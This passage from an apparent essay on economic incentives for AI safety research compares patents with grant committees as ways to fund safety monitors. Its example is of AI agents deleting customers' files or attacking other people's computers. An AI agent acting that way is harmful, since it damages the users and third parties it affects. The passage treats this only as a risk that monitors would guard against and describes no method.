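The main reply is that patents reward inventors only for what buyers will pay, which was 30 out of 100 in the example with five companies. A patent would encourage a company to invent a monitor that stops an agent from deleting its customers' files. It would do much less to encourage a monitor that stops the agent from attacking somebody else's computers, unless the law made the developer or the customer pay for the damage.

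Favouring safety inventions also gives up part of a supposed advantage of ordinary patent law, which is that no official needs to decide whether an invention is good for the world. Under special rules for safety, examiners would have to decide that. Their job would be easier than a grant committee's in one respect, because they would judge a finished invention instead of a plan. But a grant committee can ask for an experiment before it pays, and it can stop paying if the project turns into capability research.
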